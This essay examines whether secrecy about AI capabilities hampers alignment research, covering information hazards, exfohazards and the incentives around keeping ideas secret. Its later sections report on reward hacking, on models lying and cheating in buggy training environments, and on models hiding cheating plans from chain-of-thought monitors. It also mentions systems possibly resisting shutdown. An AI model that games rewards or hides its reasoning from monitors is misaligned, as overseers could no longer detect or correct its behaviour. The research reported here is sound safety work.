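# Whether AI alignment research can succeed when AI capabilities cannot be discussed openly

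## What alignment researchers keep quiet about, and why

AI alignment research tries to get AI systems to pursue the goals their developers or users intend, even when a system is more capable than the people in charge of it. "Capabilities" refers to what an AI system can do, and also to research that makes systems able to do more. Knowing what a system can do and how it works helps people steer it. But many alignment researchers avoid publicly discussing what makes AI systems more capable, because they think this could speed up the development of systems that nobody yet knows how to align. AI companies also keep much of this knowledge secret from their rivals, which keeps it from everyone else too.

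*Self censorship is probably bad for epistemology*, a post on LessWrong (a web forum where alignment researchers discuss ideas), calls this inability to talk openly a major handicap for people who hope to solve alignment. How true that is depends a lot on what people withhold and from whom.

### Where alignment ends and capabilities begin

"Alignment" and "capabilities" can be hard to tell apart in a real case. InstructGPT is a family of language models (programs that produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next) that OpenAI made from its earlier model GPT-3. GPT-3 had learned to continue text from the internet, which is a different skill from doing what a user asks. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) calls that mismatch a misalignment and describes training the model further on human judgements of its answers.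 Raters preferred the new model's output to GPT-3's 85% of the time when both models had 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They even preferred the output of a new model with 1.3 billion parameters to that of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

That is alignment by the definition above, since the model now does more of what its users intend. It also gave OpenAI a much better product without a bigger model.

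Jan Leike, one of the two leads of the OpenAI team, proposes a test in *What is the alignment problem?* A system is capable if it could do the intended task, and aligned if it does the task as well as it could. By this test, a fair part of the InstructGPT gain counts as alignment, because GPT-3 could already do many of the tasks if the user wrote the prompt carefully enough. When Ouyang and colleagues gave GPT-3 a prompt with worked examples, the raters' preference for InstructGPT shrank to 71%. But Leike admits that the test is hard to apply, because showing that a failing system is misaligned requires proving that it could have succeeded. He compares this to a customer service call in which the representative doesn't answer a question, and the caller can't easily tell whether the representative doesn't know the answer or has been told not to give it.

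Researchers also disagree about what the word "alignment" means. The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) emphasizes the objectives of AI systems more than their capabilities. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026) finds that some people use the word to mean just making a system better at its tasks, while an older usage means making sure that a very capable system does not take control from people. The paper points out that these goals can conflict. For example, getting a system to invent fewer facts is clear progress in the first sense, but someone who worries about takeover may object to it without accompanying countermeasures, because it makes the system more competent.

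Measurement has not clearly separated alignment from capabilities either. *Safetywashing* (2024) compared safety benchmarks with general ones and reports that alignment evaluations largely track a model's capabilities and the computing power used to train it. In *Core views on AI safety* (2023), the AI company Anthropic mentions a running debate among safety researchers over whether reinforcement learning from human feedback, the technique used for InstructGPT, "really" was safety research. Anthropic said it was, because its later alignment methods would have been impossible without it. So researchers who want to speak freely about alignment but keep quiet about capabilities do not yet have a rule for telling the two apart.

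### Information hazards and exfohazards

Alignment researchers keep some ideas quiet because they fear that, if capabilities advance faster than alignment, an idea that helps both may do net harm. As an invented example, suppose that researchers need ten more years to solve alignment, and that systems too capable to control without a solution are six years away. Someone then publishes an idea that saves a year of alignment work. Because capabilities research has far more people and money, the same idea brings the dangerous systems forward by two years. The shortfall grows from four years to five.

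The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the vocabulary for this worry. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The definition excludes false information, though that can also do harm. Several of Bostrom's subtypes bear on AI. A data hazard comes from dangerous details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard can exist without details, because the idea alone, or a demonstration that the thing is possible, may be all that a competent developer needs. An attention hazard can arise when someone points to information that is already public and so saves others the search.

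Bostrom's discussion of military research describes a risk close to the one alignment researchers fear. A country far ahead in weapons might invent the next generation and gain no lead from it, because the discovery leaks and its rivals catch up. Both sides then have more destructive weapons sooner than they otherwise would.

His definition covers two different situations, and in July 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest alignment organisations, asked people to stop using "infohazard" for both. Some information harms the person who learns it, such as the ending of a novel they are halfway through, and keeping quiet protects them. A cheap recipe for making nuclear weapons from household materials is different, because someone who learned it might well profit by using or selling it, but society would be much better off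 if nobody knew it. Yudkowsky wanted to keep "infohazard" for the first kind, partly because the word had acquired a mystical air that he did not want to lend to ordinary dangerous knowledge. A commenter suggested "outfohazard" for the second kind, and Yudkowsky misremembered it as "exfohazard". An exfohazard is information that helps the person who learns it but does harm if many people learn it.

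An earlier explainer for the research group Convergence Analysis instead treated the narrow reading of "information hazard" as the mistake, and suggested a new name, such as "knowledge hazard", for information that hurts the knower. The term "exfohazard", for information that is harmful to spread, makes the same distinction. Some alignment researchers have adopted it, and *Don't Share Information Exfohazardous on Others' AI-Risk Models* (2023), by Thane Ruthenis, gives insights into AI capabilities as the chief example.

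If capability ideas normally benefit whoever learns them, the worry is about their spread. *Self censorship is probably bad for epistemology* concludes that a researcher can write code, run it, learn from it and tell no one without harming the world, unless they accidentally build the dangerous system. Nobody has to enforce silence about the end of a novel, because people who haven't read it are glad not to be told. But silence about an exfohazard deprives others, including other alignment researchers, of something useful.

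### Four kinds of capability knowledge

The word "capabilities" is too broad for deciding what to keep quiet about. It covers both knowing how often a chatbot invents facts and knowing a cheaper way to train one, but a rival company would pay much more for the second. Four kinds of knowledge need separate names, but the field has not settled on any, so this section uses plain descriptions.

Performance knowledge is knowledge of what existing systems can and cannot do. For example, on tasks such as summarization, where the answer should contain only information from the supplied text, InstructGPT made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Anyone with access to the two models could have measured this without knowing how OpenAI trained them. Performance knowledge seems the most harmless of the four kinds, but Bostrom's point about demonstrations still applies, because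 competitors learn that something is possible from evidence that a system can do it. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that it tried to be careful about demonstrating frontier capabilities even when it published nothing about how it had achieved them.

Construction knowledge is knowledge of how developers build and train existing systems. Ouyang and colleagues described how they trained InstructGPT in three steps. First, they collected demonstrations of good answers, with about 13,000 training prompts, and trained GPT-3 to imitate them. Next, their contractors ranked alternative answers to prompts from a set of about 33,000, and the team trained a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer people would prefer. Finally, they had the first model answer some 31,000 further prompts and adjusted it towards answers that the reward model scored highly. Somebody who knows this can ask questions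 that would not occur to a person who knew only the 21% figure. For example, because the reward model is trained to predict what raters prefer, they can ask what happens on tasks where raters cannot tell a good answer from a bad one.

Improvement knowledge consists of ideas, not yet in general use, that would make systems more capable. InstructGPT is again a small example. The extra training made the model worse at some standard tests of reading comprehension and translation, a loss the team called an "alignment tax". They found that they could recover most of it by mixing in further updates on the kind of text GPT-3 had originally learned from. Before publication, this technique was improvement knowledge held by a few people at OpenAI. Afterwards, anyone could read about it, and it was on its way to becoming construction knowledge. Ideas therefore move from one kind to the other over time,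 and an improvement stays secret only until its finder reveals it or somebody else discovers it.

Forecast knowledge is a detailed view of which methods will lead to much more capable systems. For example, Anthropic's account of its origins describes how some of its future staff noticed in the mid-2010s that larger AI systems were consistently smarter, and guessed that the total computing budget for training might matter more than anything else. In 2019 several of the company's future founders made this guess precise with scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to its size and the amount of data it learns from. People who held this view early had a good idea of where to invest money, even without a new algorithm or secrets about any existing system. Forecast knowledge is also the kind most likely to be wrong. The same founders thought in 2019 that logical reasoning, long-term memory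 and a few other things might stop progress, but by 2023 they considered several of these obstacles overcome.

### Who keeps silent, and whom they shut out

*Self censorship is probably bad for epistemology* is about individuals who censor themselves. No authority on LessWrong forbids discussing capabilities, but according to the post, users hold back because they believe they should, and peers rebuke those who don't. They withhold more than new ideas. Some avoid mentioning a published paper that they think made a big advance, so as not to give it a larger audience (attention hazard, in the terms above). Some don't share their opinion of what ingredients artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a system that can do most intellectual work people can do) would need, which is forecast knowledge.

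Ruthenis would extend this restraint to ideas that the listener thinks are harmless. Alignment researchers have very different views of the risk, and they often think each other's secrets are silly. If everyone repeats whatever seems harmless to them, he argues, either the ideas that are actually dangerous will get out too, or people will stop confiding in anyone who disagrees with them. He therefore asks researchers to keep a worried colleague's idea private unless they already knew it or later find it independently. One reader objected that some people consider everything too dangerous to spread. The exception for ideas known or found independently partly answers this objection, but the more worried person in a conversation still gets to decide what the other may repeat.

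This sort of silence shuts out newcomers and people working alone, who don't have trusted friends in the field to share the idea with them over lunch. *Consider keeping your threat models private* makes this point about a related proposal, that people should stop posting new accounts of how AI systems might cause harm, in case developers' web crawlers feed them into training data. Researchers outside the major organisations would then find it harder to learn about the risks that the leading groups take most seriously.

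When an organisation closes its research for safety reasons, its staff can still, at least in principle, discuss with one another knowledge about improving AI that they would never put on a forum. Outsiders lose access to that knowledge, including alignment researchers at other organisations who share the same worries. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that it generally did not publish its capabilities research, such as work that makes language models more efficient, because it did not want to speed up progress. It also said that it had trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and had chosen at that point to use it for safety research rather than release it. MIRI has closed much of its research too, and *Information Hazards*, LessWrong's index page on the subject, lists an internal infohazard policy that the alignment company Conjecture posted in July 2022.

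A company can have commercial reasons to keep research secret even if it has no worries about AI. Bostrom lists competitors obtaining a firm's intellectual property as a hazard, and notes that firms guard against it with non-disclosure agreements, physical security, and even pay schemes that discourage staff from leaving. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, have as much reason to protect knowledge of how to build their models as knowledge of how to improve them. Trade secrecy therefore covers more than a safety policy aimed only at new advances. In practice, commercial and safety motives overlap. Anthropic sells its models, so it has a commercial reason to keep efficiency gains private whatever its other reasons are. An outsider cannot tell how much each motive contributes.

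Trade secrecy is meant to keep information from rivals, but it also keeps it from outside alignment researchers and others who have no interest in building a competing model. *Harmful Information Management Practices in Frontier AI Development* (Ezell and Bucknall, 2025) lists auditors, regulators, insurers and users among those who need credible evidence about the risks of AI systems, and observes that developers often control how that evidence is produced and who sees it. It adds that this control also operates inside the firms, so even employees of a frontier developer may not learn what the company knows.

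## The argument that silence handicaps the field

*Self censorship is probably bad for epistemology* introduces LessWrong's habit of self-censorship through a parable. People in an unnamed place believe that some true ideas are too risky to say aloud, even to someone the ideas wouldn't harm or offend. The post argues that this makes it much harder for them to reason as a group.

### The argument in numbered steps

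The post makes its case informally and in a few paragraphs. Written out in full, the argument runs like this:

1. To align AI systems, researchers need to know a good deal about capabilities.
2. Alignment researchers cannot discuss capabilities openly.
3. A group that cannot discuss what it needs to know reasons worse.
4. The harm that silence prevents is smaller than the harm that this worse reasoning does.
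5. So silence about capabilities is a major handicap, and the field should put much more effort into removing it.

"Cannot" in the second step is too strong if taken literally, because plenty of capabilities research is public and alignment researchers are free to discuss it. But the argument works just as well if researchers hold back often enough that their colleagues miss things they need.

The fourth step is added here because the post contains no direct argument for it. Without it, the argument shows only that silence is a handicap, and some handicaps are worth accepting. A surgeon's gloves dull her sense of touch, but she should still wear them. Someone could accept that silence slows alignment research and still favour silence because they think it delays dangerous systems even more.

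However, a weaker version of the fourth step is enough to support most of the post's proposed remedies. These remedies, such as groups of people who trust each other to keep secrets, would let researchers talk without telling the whole world. The case for them requires only that silence does more harm than limited sharing would, which is much easier to show.

The post's author also concedes some need for secrecy, and would not publish a working design for a strong AGI any more than instructions for making a nuclear weapon out of a microwave oven. So the disagreement is about which capability knowledge to withhold. A working design is about as dangerous as such knowledge gets, and an opinion about somebody else's published paper is far less dangerous. The post doesn't offer a rule for the many cases in between.

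Its account of why a group reasons worse is short but plausible. When a conversation gets close to a risky idea, the speaker sometimes finds a way to convey something roughly similar, but more often drops that line of thought. The damage then spreads to subjects that don't look risky, because facts about the world are connected. For example, two people discussing how governments should regulate AI may need to know whether present methods will be enough to produce AGI. If one has a good reason to think so but won't share it, the discussion of regulation suffers too.

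### Disputes that rest on withheld models

Seth Herd, who worked in computational neuroscience for about two decades before turning to alignment, has suggested that silence is handicapping the field's main debates. Researchers disagree about strategy, how hard alignment is, and how soon AGI will arrive. He thinks these disagreements all depend on people's gears-level models of AGI, meaning accounts of its working parts that are detailed enough to predict what happens when one part changes. People keep these models to themselves because a correct one might help somebody build AGI. They have more reason to withhold a model the better it is, so the public debate is left with abstractions.

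Herd's views show how this could work. He compares current language models to people who cannot remember their experiences and have little ability to plan or control themselves. He thinks adding those abilities might well turn the models into AGI, and that developers could probably align such a system by giving it the goal of following instructions. To him, AGI systems built in other ways look much harder to align, partly because they wouldn't "think" in English.

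Suppose a researcher with this picture in mind argues with someone who expects AGI to come from a new learning algorithm copied from the brain, one that doesn't use language internally. The first says alignment is difficult but feasible, and the second says it is close to hopeless. They could spend an afternoon arguing about whether human values are too complicated to teach to a machine and not realize they are imagining different machines, because they would find that out only if one of them described the machine they had in mind.

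In *MIRI's communications strategy, with the public and with us*, Herd says that not talking about gears-level models "massively hampers the alignment discussion". Herd is trying to explain why people who all know the arguments well disagree so widely about the chance of catastrophe. MIRI's leaders put it above 90%, while Paul Christiano and Rohin Shah, two other long-standing alignment researchers, put it much lower. The disagreement worries Herd because it suggests that the field does not yet understand its subject, and because it makes the two camps contradict each other in public. One camp has to argue that pressing on will almost certainly fail and the other that it might succeed, and outsiders can use the quarrel as an excuse to ignore both.

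But withheld models are only one item in his explanation, which he put together by reading back through old discussion threads. He also lists:

- whether people allow for how badly humans and their organisations handle difficult projects;
- whether the success of language models at understanding human values will carry over to more capable systems;
- whether alignment means serving the values of all humanity or just following instructions;
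- what people mean by "AGI", which some apply to near-term tools and others to autonomous superintelligence;
- whether a very capable system would have to resist being shut down or having its goals changed.

Researchers can discuss nearly all of this without making AI more capable. For example, pointing out that engineering teams quarrel and cut corners doesn't speed up AI development. Yet these disagreements persist too, and Herd complains that the threads about them end in minutiae and generalities. So silence probably explains some of the confusion, but not most of it.

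How much this argument explains also depends on whose view is in question. As Herd reconstructs it, MIRI's case for pessimism is that developers will build AI that is better than humans and pursues goals on its own, that its goals won't match human goals closely enough, and that disaster will follow. This case doesn't depend on the speed of progress or the method of takeover. The details of one particular design won't move someone who is convinced that it holds for any sufficiently capable mind. But people who think some designs would match human goals much more closely than others need those details, so they lose the most when others withhold them.

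The claim that the best models are the least discussed assumes that researchers can judge how good their models are. If they judge this badly, those most confident in their models stay silent, and nobody can say whether the withheld models are better than the published ones.

As a neuroscientist, Herd was reluctant to publish his full theories in case someone used them to speed up AI. He has since published his alignment plan in some detail, but says he still hasn't had enough careful criticism to know whether it is wishful thinking. Publishing an idea lets other people criticize it, but only if they find the time to read it.

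### How an error survives when nobody hears it

The most detailed case against secrecy comes from an alignment researcher who entered the field broadly in favour of it and changed his mind after seeing it in practice. He would still want anyone who discovered a way to make training a hundred times faster to keep it secret. But he argues that people treat many ordinary ideas as if they were breakthroughs of that kind, and that secrecy keeps them from finding out that they are wrong.

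For example, suppose Ana, an alignment researcher, notices that language models spend much of their training on text they can already predict well. It occurs to her that a developer could halve the cost of training by skipping that text. Suppose also that several teams have already tried this, and the savings they found in small models disappeared in large ones.

Ana could discover this by running an experiment. But such experiments take weeks of fiddly work, and she is uncomfortable doing capabilities research at all, so she doesn't run one and never sees the idea fail.

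Ana could also search the literature. But a thorough search is tedious, and people usually do one because they plan to pursue an idea. Ana plans to bury hers, so searching would seem to her a waste of effort. Even if she did search, she might be misled, because papers reporting that a plausible idea didn't work are hard to publish. An idea that looks untried may be one that several PhD students tried and abandoned.

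A colleague who had worked on training large models might have told Ana within a minute that everyone tries this and it doesn't scale. But Ana tells her colleagues only that she has thought of something that would bring AGI closer and can't discuss it. They can't assess the claim, and some of them trust her and start to think that AGI is nearer than they had supposed.

Ana mistakenly believes that training will soon cost half as much, so she drops an alignment project that would take five years to produce results and starts a weaker one that might produce them in two. Her colleagues consider doing the same. Nobody can correct her belief because she hasn't told anyone about it.

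She also concludes that dangerous ideas are easy to come up with, since hers took one afternoon, and she is quicker to believe in the next one she has. If ten researchers each keep 20 ideas secret over several years and give each idea an even chance of working, they will believe they have about 100 breakthroughs. If only one in 20 works, they have ten. Researchers who had tested or discussed their ideas would have noticed after the first few disappointments that they were overestimating them.

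The critic says he has seen the core of this story many times. People told him they had an idea that might substantially advance capabilities, but kept it secret. When they later told him the idea, he recognized it as one that had been in the published literature for years, with very mixed evidence that it worked. The mixed evidence was why the idea had not caught on and why they hadn't heard of it.

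He thinks outsiders should expect this. Far more people work on capabilities than on alignment. They share results freely, or did until recently, and can learn fairly quickly from experiments whether something works, so somebody has probably already tried most of the simple ideas. If an alignment researcher spots an apparently obvious improvement, it might be real, but it would be odd for everyone else to have missed it.

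Public silence is only partly responsible for Ana's mistake. A rule against spreading capability ideas would still allow her to test one privately, and *Self censorship is probably bad for epistemology* recommends this. If she had followed this advice, the experiment might have corrected her. But a small experiment could also have misled her, since in this story the trick does work on small models. She would still have needed the colleague who knew that it doesn't scale.

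### Who gains from a secret, and who is shut out

The same critic argues that secrecy not only leads to honest mistakes but also changes the incentives for making claims. Somebody who says they have an idea too dangerous to share implies that they are clever enough to have thought of it and responsible enough to keep it quiet. The listener can't check either, and if the idea is worthless, nobody finds out and the claimant's reputation doesn't suffer. The critic compares this to a market in which traders can bet that a price will rise but never that it will fall, so the price ends up too high even if every trader is sincere.

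He offers another comparison, which he admits is uncharitable. The guests at a party of socialist intellectuals all say that they have ideas for billion-dollar companies but are too principled to start them. One of them might be right, but a sensible listener would want some evidence, and there won't be any because the guests refuse to start the companies.

Inside an organisation, access to secrets can become a mark of status. Junior staff report possible hazards to a manager, who decides how dangerous they are, so senior people learn more of the secrets. An invitation to join a restricted project becomes a sign of trust. Staff who can't tell their colleagues what they are working on lose the benefit of explaining a problem to someone else, and they may well wonder why the organisation hired people it doesn't trust. Some of this ranking is reasonable if senior people are better at judging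 hazards, but in the critic's experience status usually matters more than judgement.

Secrecy also protects leaders from challenge. A director who cancels a project can say that the reasons are too dangerous to explain. The staff can't tell a good secret reason from a bad one, or from no reason at all, and anyone who presses the point looks careless about safety. A group can defend its basic assumptions in the same way and gradually stop questioning them. The critic attributes most of this to ordinary social dynamics among well-meaning people. He adds that a dishonest leader could do worse, for example by using secrecy rules to stop staff from sharing what they know about bad behaviour, or to threaten a whistleblower.

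Newcomers may have the greatest need for information about capabilities, but they hear the least. The critic thinks this is especially harmful because he expects alignment to be solved by many contributors rather than mostly by a single genius. He gives the example of 2012, when a neural network called AlexNet persuaded much of the field to take up deep learning. If the experts of that year had kept every later advance to themselves, most of the people who went on to make progress in machine learning would never have started. Alignment has fewer researchers than capabilities and, in his view, slower feedback, so it can't easily spare more newcomers.

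This part of his case depends least on people misjudging how dangerous their ideas are. Even if every secret were as dangerous as its owner thought, newcomers would still lack knowledge they needed.

### How good is the evidence?

These mechanisms make it plausible that a silent group reasons worse. The size of the effect is harder to judge, partly because listeners can sometimes correct for what they are not told. *Heads I Win, Tails?—Never Heard of Her* (Davis, 2019) includes a model of selective reporting that helps identify when they can.

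In the model, reality is a die that comes up green, blue or gray, and people may report whichever rolls they like. Gray rolls are always safe to report, but in a city run by the Green faction, anyone who reports more than one blue roll for every three green ones is suspected of being a secret Blue. The further they go past that ratio, the more their neighbours punish them. This punishment is typically informal, with no official censor.

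Suppose a resident sees 90 rolls, 30 of each colour. To stay out of trouble, she reports every green and gray roll but only ten of the blue ones. A visitor who takes this at face value will conclude that green comes up three times as often as blue. A visitor who knows the local custom will be suspicious, because ten blues to 30 greens is exactly the limit. But a resident who had really seen only ten blues would have given the same report. The visitor can recover the truth only by also knowing that there were 90 rolls. The reports add up to 70, so the 20 missing rolls must be blue.

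The damage from silence depends on whether people know how much their colleagues are leaving out. In alignment they generally don't. A researcher may know that others are holding back ideas about capabilities, but not whether there are five such ideas or 500, or whether any of them work. Even if each researcher privately worked out what was missing, they would still need to discuss their conclusions openly to plan and act as a group.

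Silence about capabilities may bias the public record, though less one-sidedly than in the Green city of Davis's model. People can usually safely post an argument that some method will never lead to AGI, but they tend to keep detailed arguments that it will to themselves. A reader could therefore find many specific reasons for doubt, alongside alarmed researchers who won't explain their alarm. The model shows only that such a pattern can mislead people, not how often it has done so on LessWrong.

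The evidence that secrecy has misled people in practice is mostly personal experience. The critic of secrecy describes what he saw, but he doesn't count how many secret ideas turned out to be old or useless, or compare researchers who keep secrets with researchers who don't. His sample is also biased, since he could only judge the ideas that people eventually told him. Someone with a really dangerous idea may have been more careful, in which case the secrets he heard were worse than average. Researchers could measure this properly by writing down their secret ideas, sealing them with a date, and opening them five years later to see how many were new at the time and how many worked.

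His account fits the experience of another researcher, who wrote in a LessWrong discussion that while learning about deep learning, he constantly had ideas for improving things and tried them out. Usually they didn't work, somebody had already done them, or the matter was more complicated than he had thought. He learned a great deal from this. If he had avoided testing his ideas for fear of speeding up AI, he says, he would have understood AI much less well and worried much more that AGI was imminent, because he would still have believed in all his ideas. Ana also made the mistake of believing in untested ideas.

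A participant in that discussion who is considerably more worried about capabilities research agreed with much of this. He wrote that most people's early ideas about machine learning are doomed, and that they find this out mainly through experience. He disagreed about what sort of experience they need. In his view, a student can learn by reproducing published results and checking how well they hold up, without trying to beat the best existing systems, and anyone who does stumble on something important can keep it private and stop working on it. The two people are on opposite sides of the wider argument, so their agreement about the value of testing is better evidence than either report alone, though still weak. It also supports private testing more than public discussion.

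The critic of secrecy goes further, proposing that people call an idea hazardous only when they have strong evidence for it, including evidence that it works at scale on real systems. Another alignment researcher, who expects AGI to require discoveries beyond present methods, has several objections. In one, he imagines a world with modern aircraft and no rockets. The first rockets would perform far worse than aircraft for a long time, and many wouldn't fly at all. Inventing rocket fuel would be a real step towards space travel, but no test on an aircraft would reveal that. He suspects that the most hazardous AI research today comes from obscure theoretical neuroscientists whose models do nothing impressive yet.

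If he is right, some dangerous ideas would fail the critic's test, and their owners would publish them. But his example also makes silence look more harmful in one respect. Only other people's criticism can correct an idea that nobody can test yet, and an owner who can't show the idea to anyone won't get that criticism.

He also thinks the danger depends on who is speaking and to whom. Someone has probably already proposed the missing discovery, whatever it is, and been ignored. An unknown person who proposes it again will probably be ignored too. The same words could have a real effect if they came from a prominent scientist giving a keynote address, someone who controls research funding, or someone who releases working code with them. A group that judges only the idea, and not the speaker and the audience, will silence many people whom no developer would have listened to.

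The objector does not dismiss the critic's experience, but he doubts that it is typical. The critic had worked at Conjecture, which, as the objector understood it, wanted to be ahead of everyone else in some aspects of AI capabilities. Secrets probably carry more prestige in a company like that than among people whose alignment research doesn't depend on being ahead.

Finally, he defends keeping quiet. If capabilities researchers are likely to find and publish an idea before AGI arrives anyway, an alignment researcher can set it aside, work on something else and wait. If the idea is wrong, they have lost very little. This seems right as long as they actually set it aside. Ana told no one about her idea, but she kept believing it and changed her research plans because of it.

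## How much of alignment depends on knowing capabilities in detail

The argument against silence about capabilities assumes that researchers need to know a good deal about them to align AI systems. How much they need to know depends on what they are working on. A philosopher asking what an AI system should value can ignore facts that are essential to an engineer trying to stop one from cheating on its tests.

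### Six alignment tasks

The table rates six tasks by how much they depend on knowing what existing systems can do (performance), how developers build them (construction), how to improve them (improvement) and where progress will come from (forecast). The ratings are rough, and people who do this work might well change some of them.

| Task | Performance | Construction | Improvement | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
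| Stating what we want from an AI | some | some | little | some |
| Theory of rational agency | little | little | little | some |
| Supervising work humans cannot check | much | some | little | much |
| Interpreting a model's internals | some | much | some | some |
| Preventing reward hacking | much | much | little | some |
| Monitoring chain of thought | much | much | much | some |

People can argue about what they want from an AI, such as whether it should help a user who is making a bad financial decision, without knowing how it works. But someone then has to make the AI act on the answer, and how precisely they must specify it depends on how the AI gets its goals. A chatbot can take instructions in English and usually interprets them sensibly. Older systems often learned from a reward function, a piece of code that scored their behaviour, and they could score well without doing what anyone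 wanted. For example, a program called PlayFun avoided losing at Tetris by pausing the game forever.

In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher who studies how AGI modeled on the brain might work, says many researchers stopped worrying about such failures once ChatGPT arrived. He expects the failures to return, because he thinks future AGI will again get its goals from reward functions in code. If he is right, people will have to state what they want far more exactly than chatbot users do.

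The theory of rational agency studies idealized decision-makers that choose actions based on their beliefs and goals. One of its questions is whether such an agent would let people switch it off if being switched off kept it from reaching its goal. A mathematician can work on this question without access to an AI system. But the mathematics won't show whether the systems developers eventually build will resemble the agents in the theory.

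Supervising work that humans cannot check takes much more knowledge of real systems. When a model writes a program too long for anyone to read, a researcher might use another model to check it. The researcher needs to know how good the checker is at finding mistakes and how good the writer is at hiding them, and both can change with every new model. They also need to know how the checker's verdicts are used to train the writer, because the writer may learn to produce whatever the checker approves.

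Interpreting a model's internals means using its parameters and the numbers that pass through it as it runs to work out what it is computing. Nobody can do this through a chat window. A method that suits one design may also fail on the next, so researchers would save effort if they knew which designs were coming. But they lack more than knowledge. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) expect that turning interpretability into reliable tools for overseeing AI agents will take further breakthroughs.

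Reward hacking is when a system gets a high score in a way its trainers didn't intend, as PlayFun did. To prevent it, a researcher has to know what the trainers rewarded and where the loopholes were. According to Byrnes, early attempts to train language models on tasks with checkable answers used buggy practice environments, in which models could succeed by lying and cheating. Outsiders who see a finished model cheat can't see which environment it learned that from.

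Even insiders can struggle to tell what a model has learned. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites the example of an agent whose trainers rewarded it for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to run to the right, whether or not that led to the coin. The paper, which is about measuring how far a model is seeking reward, is a collaboration between OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research.

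Most practical alignment work depends on detailed knowledge of capabilities, but theoretical work mostly doesn't. The practical work mainly requires knowledge of existing systems. Ideas for better systems, which people worried about acceleration most want to keep private, matter much less, except to researchers who monitor the chain of thought.

### Reading a model's chain of thought

A model's chain of thought is the intermediate reasoning it writes out before its answer. Developers use automated monitors, usually other language models, to read this text and flag signs of misbehaviour. Korbak and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, give two reasons why this can work. Models need to write out their reasoning to complete hard enough tasks, and they tend to do so even when they don't need to.

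Nearly all frontier models are Transformers, which produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time by passing numbers through a fixed stack of layers. Information moves only from earlier layers to later ones, so to carry a result from the top of the stack back to the bottom, the model has to write it down as a token and read it again. Solving a problem that takes more consecutive steps than the stack allows therefore leaves a written trace, which people can usually read because models learn from human text.

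During one training run, OpenAI had GPT-4o read the reasoning of what was then its most advanced model. *CoT Monitoring* (2025) reports that this monitor caught reward hacking in programming tasks much better than one that saw only the model's actions and outputs.

Some of the theory of monitoring needs no details of any particular model. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) calls the prompt X, the chain of thought Z and the model's final output O. Reading the chain of thought can help a monitor only if the conditional mutual information, I(Z;O|X), is greater than zero. It measures how much Z reveals about O to someone who already knows X.

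Suppose a model cheats half the time on a certain prompt, and we care only about whether the output involves cheating. A monitor that has seen only the prompt has one bit of uncertainty, as with a fair coin toss. If the model's chain of thought, Z, contains an admission of cheating exactly when the model cheats, reading Z removes the whole bit. If Z is the same bland paragraph either way, even a perfect monitor can't use it to reduce the uncertainty.

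Monitors can do worse when given more to read, although an ideal monitor would ignore anything unhelpful. In a simulated test by the UK's AI Security Institute, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra checked another OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra, for violations. The monitor missed 19% of violations when it saw only the actions, and 51% when it also saw the full chain of thought. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) reports this result and notes that OpenAI has not explained it or said how many cases the comparison included. Excuses in the chain of thought may have misled the monitor. In other tests, reading the reasoning helped.

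Training strongly affects how informative a model's chain of thought is. If developers penalize a model for writing that it plans to cheat, it may learn to leave out the plan and still cheat. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) points out that rewarding short reasoning can remove information a monitor needs, but also finds that developers can train models to reason in ways that are more useful to monitors.

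OpenAI tries not to grade chains of thought, but it accidentally did so in some training runs because the automated graders that scored a model's work could also see its reasoning. OpenAI's paper, *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* (2026), reports no clear loss of monitorability but does not rule out effects that are harder to measure. Anthropic has made the same mistake in about 8% of the training episodes for several of its models.

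The safety organisation Redwood Research reviewed OpenAI's evidence and mostly agreed with its conclusion. But *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* (2026), which Redwood published, also shows why an outsider can't settle the matter. The affected grader scored 1.5% of the attempts in the training of one model, GPT-5.4 Thinking. Suppose the model mentioned wanting power in one in a thousand of those attempts, and the grader marked it down. The penalised attempts would be a tiny share of the run, but the run may have been so large that they would still exceed the training in almost all the published research on how quickly monitorability degrades. OpenAI knows how large the run was but doesn't disclose it because the figure is commercially sensitive.

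### How the problem changes with capability

What researchers need to know also depends on which systems they hope to align. Some think about systems less capable than people, some about systems roughly as capable, and some about superintelligence. They often don't say which they mean, and then misunderstand each other.

Some alignment problems shrink as systems improve. A weak system may do harm because it misunderstands what people want. A superintelligence would probably understand human values better than any ethicist, and it could explain its beliefs if somebody found a way to make it answer honestly. It would also have reason to avoid accidents while trying out new strategies, since an accident could stop it from reaching its goals. But it might still cause side effects that it knows people would object to.

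Other problems get worse as systems become more capable. A system weaker than people may form plans to gain influence that nobody notices, but it won't get far with them. A system as capable as people might succeed. One far more capable might also reason with concepts that no human can follow, so nobody could check even its best explanation. Commercial pressure may also favor systems that people can't interpret. A participant in a LessWrong discussion said that quantitative hedge funds learned long ago that their most reliable trading signals were the ones people could least interpret, because rivals copy any signal they can understand.

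Calling a system "superhuman" can also hide a dangerous imbalance between its abilities. Suppose system A is 100 times better than people at designing viruses but only twice as good at judging what is safe, while system B is the reverse. Both are superhuman at both tasks, but most people would much rather give B a laboratory.

Some researchers think the core problem at every level of capability is that a system could have done what someone wanted and didn't. On this view, a map app and a superintelligence can both be misaligned. Even if they are right, the solutions may differ between levels. A person can approve every step a weak system takes, but this stops working when the steps become too numerous or too strange to check.

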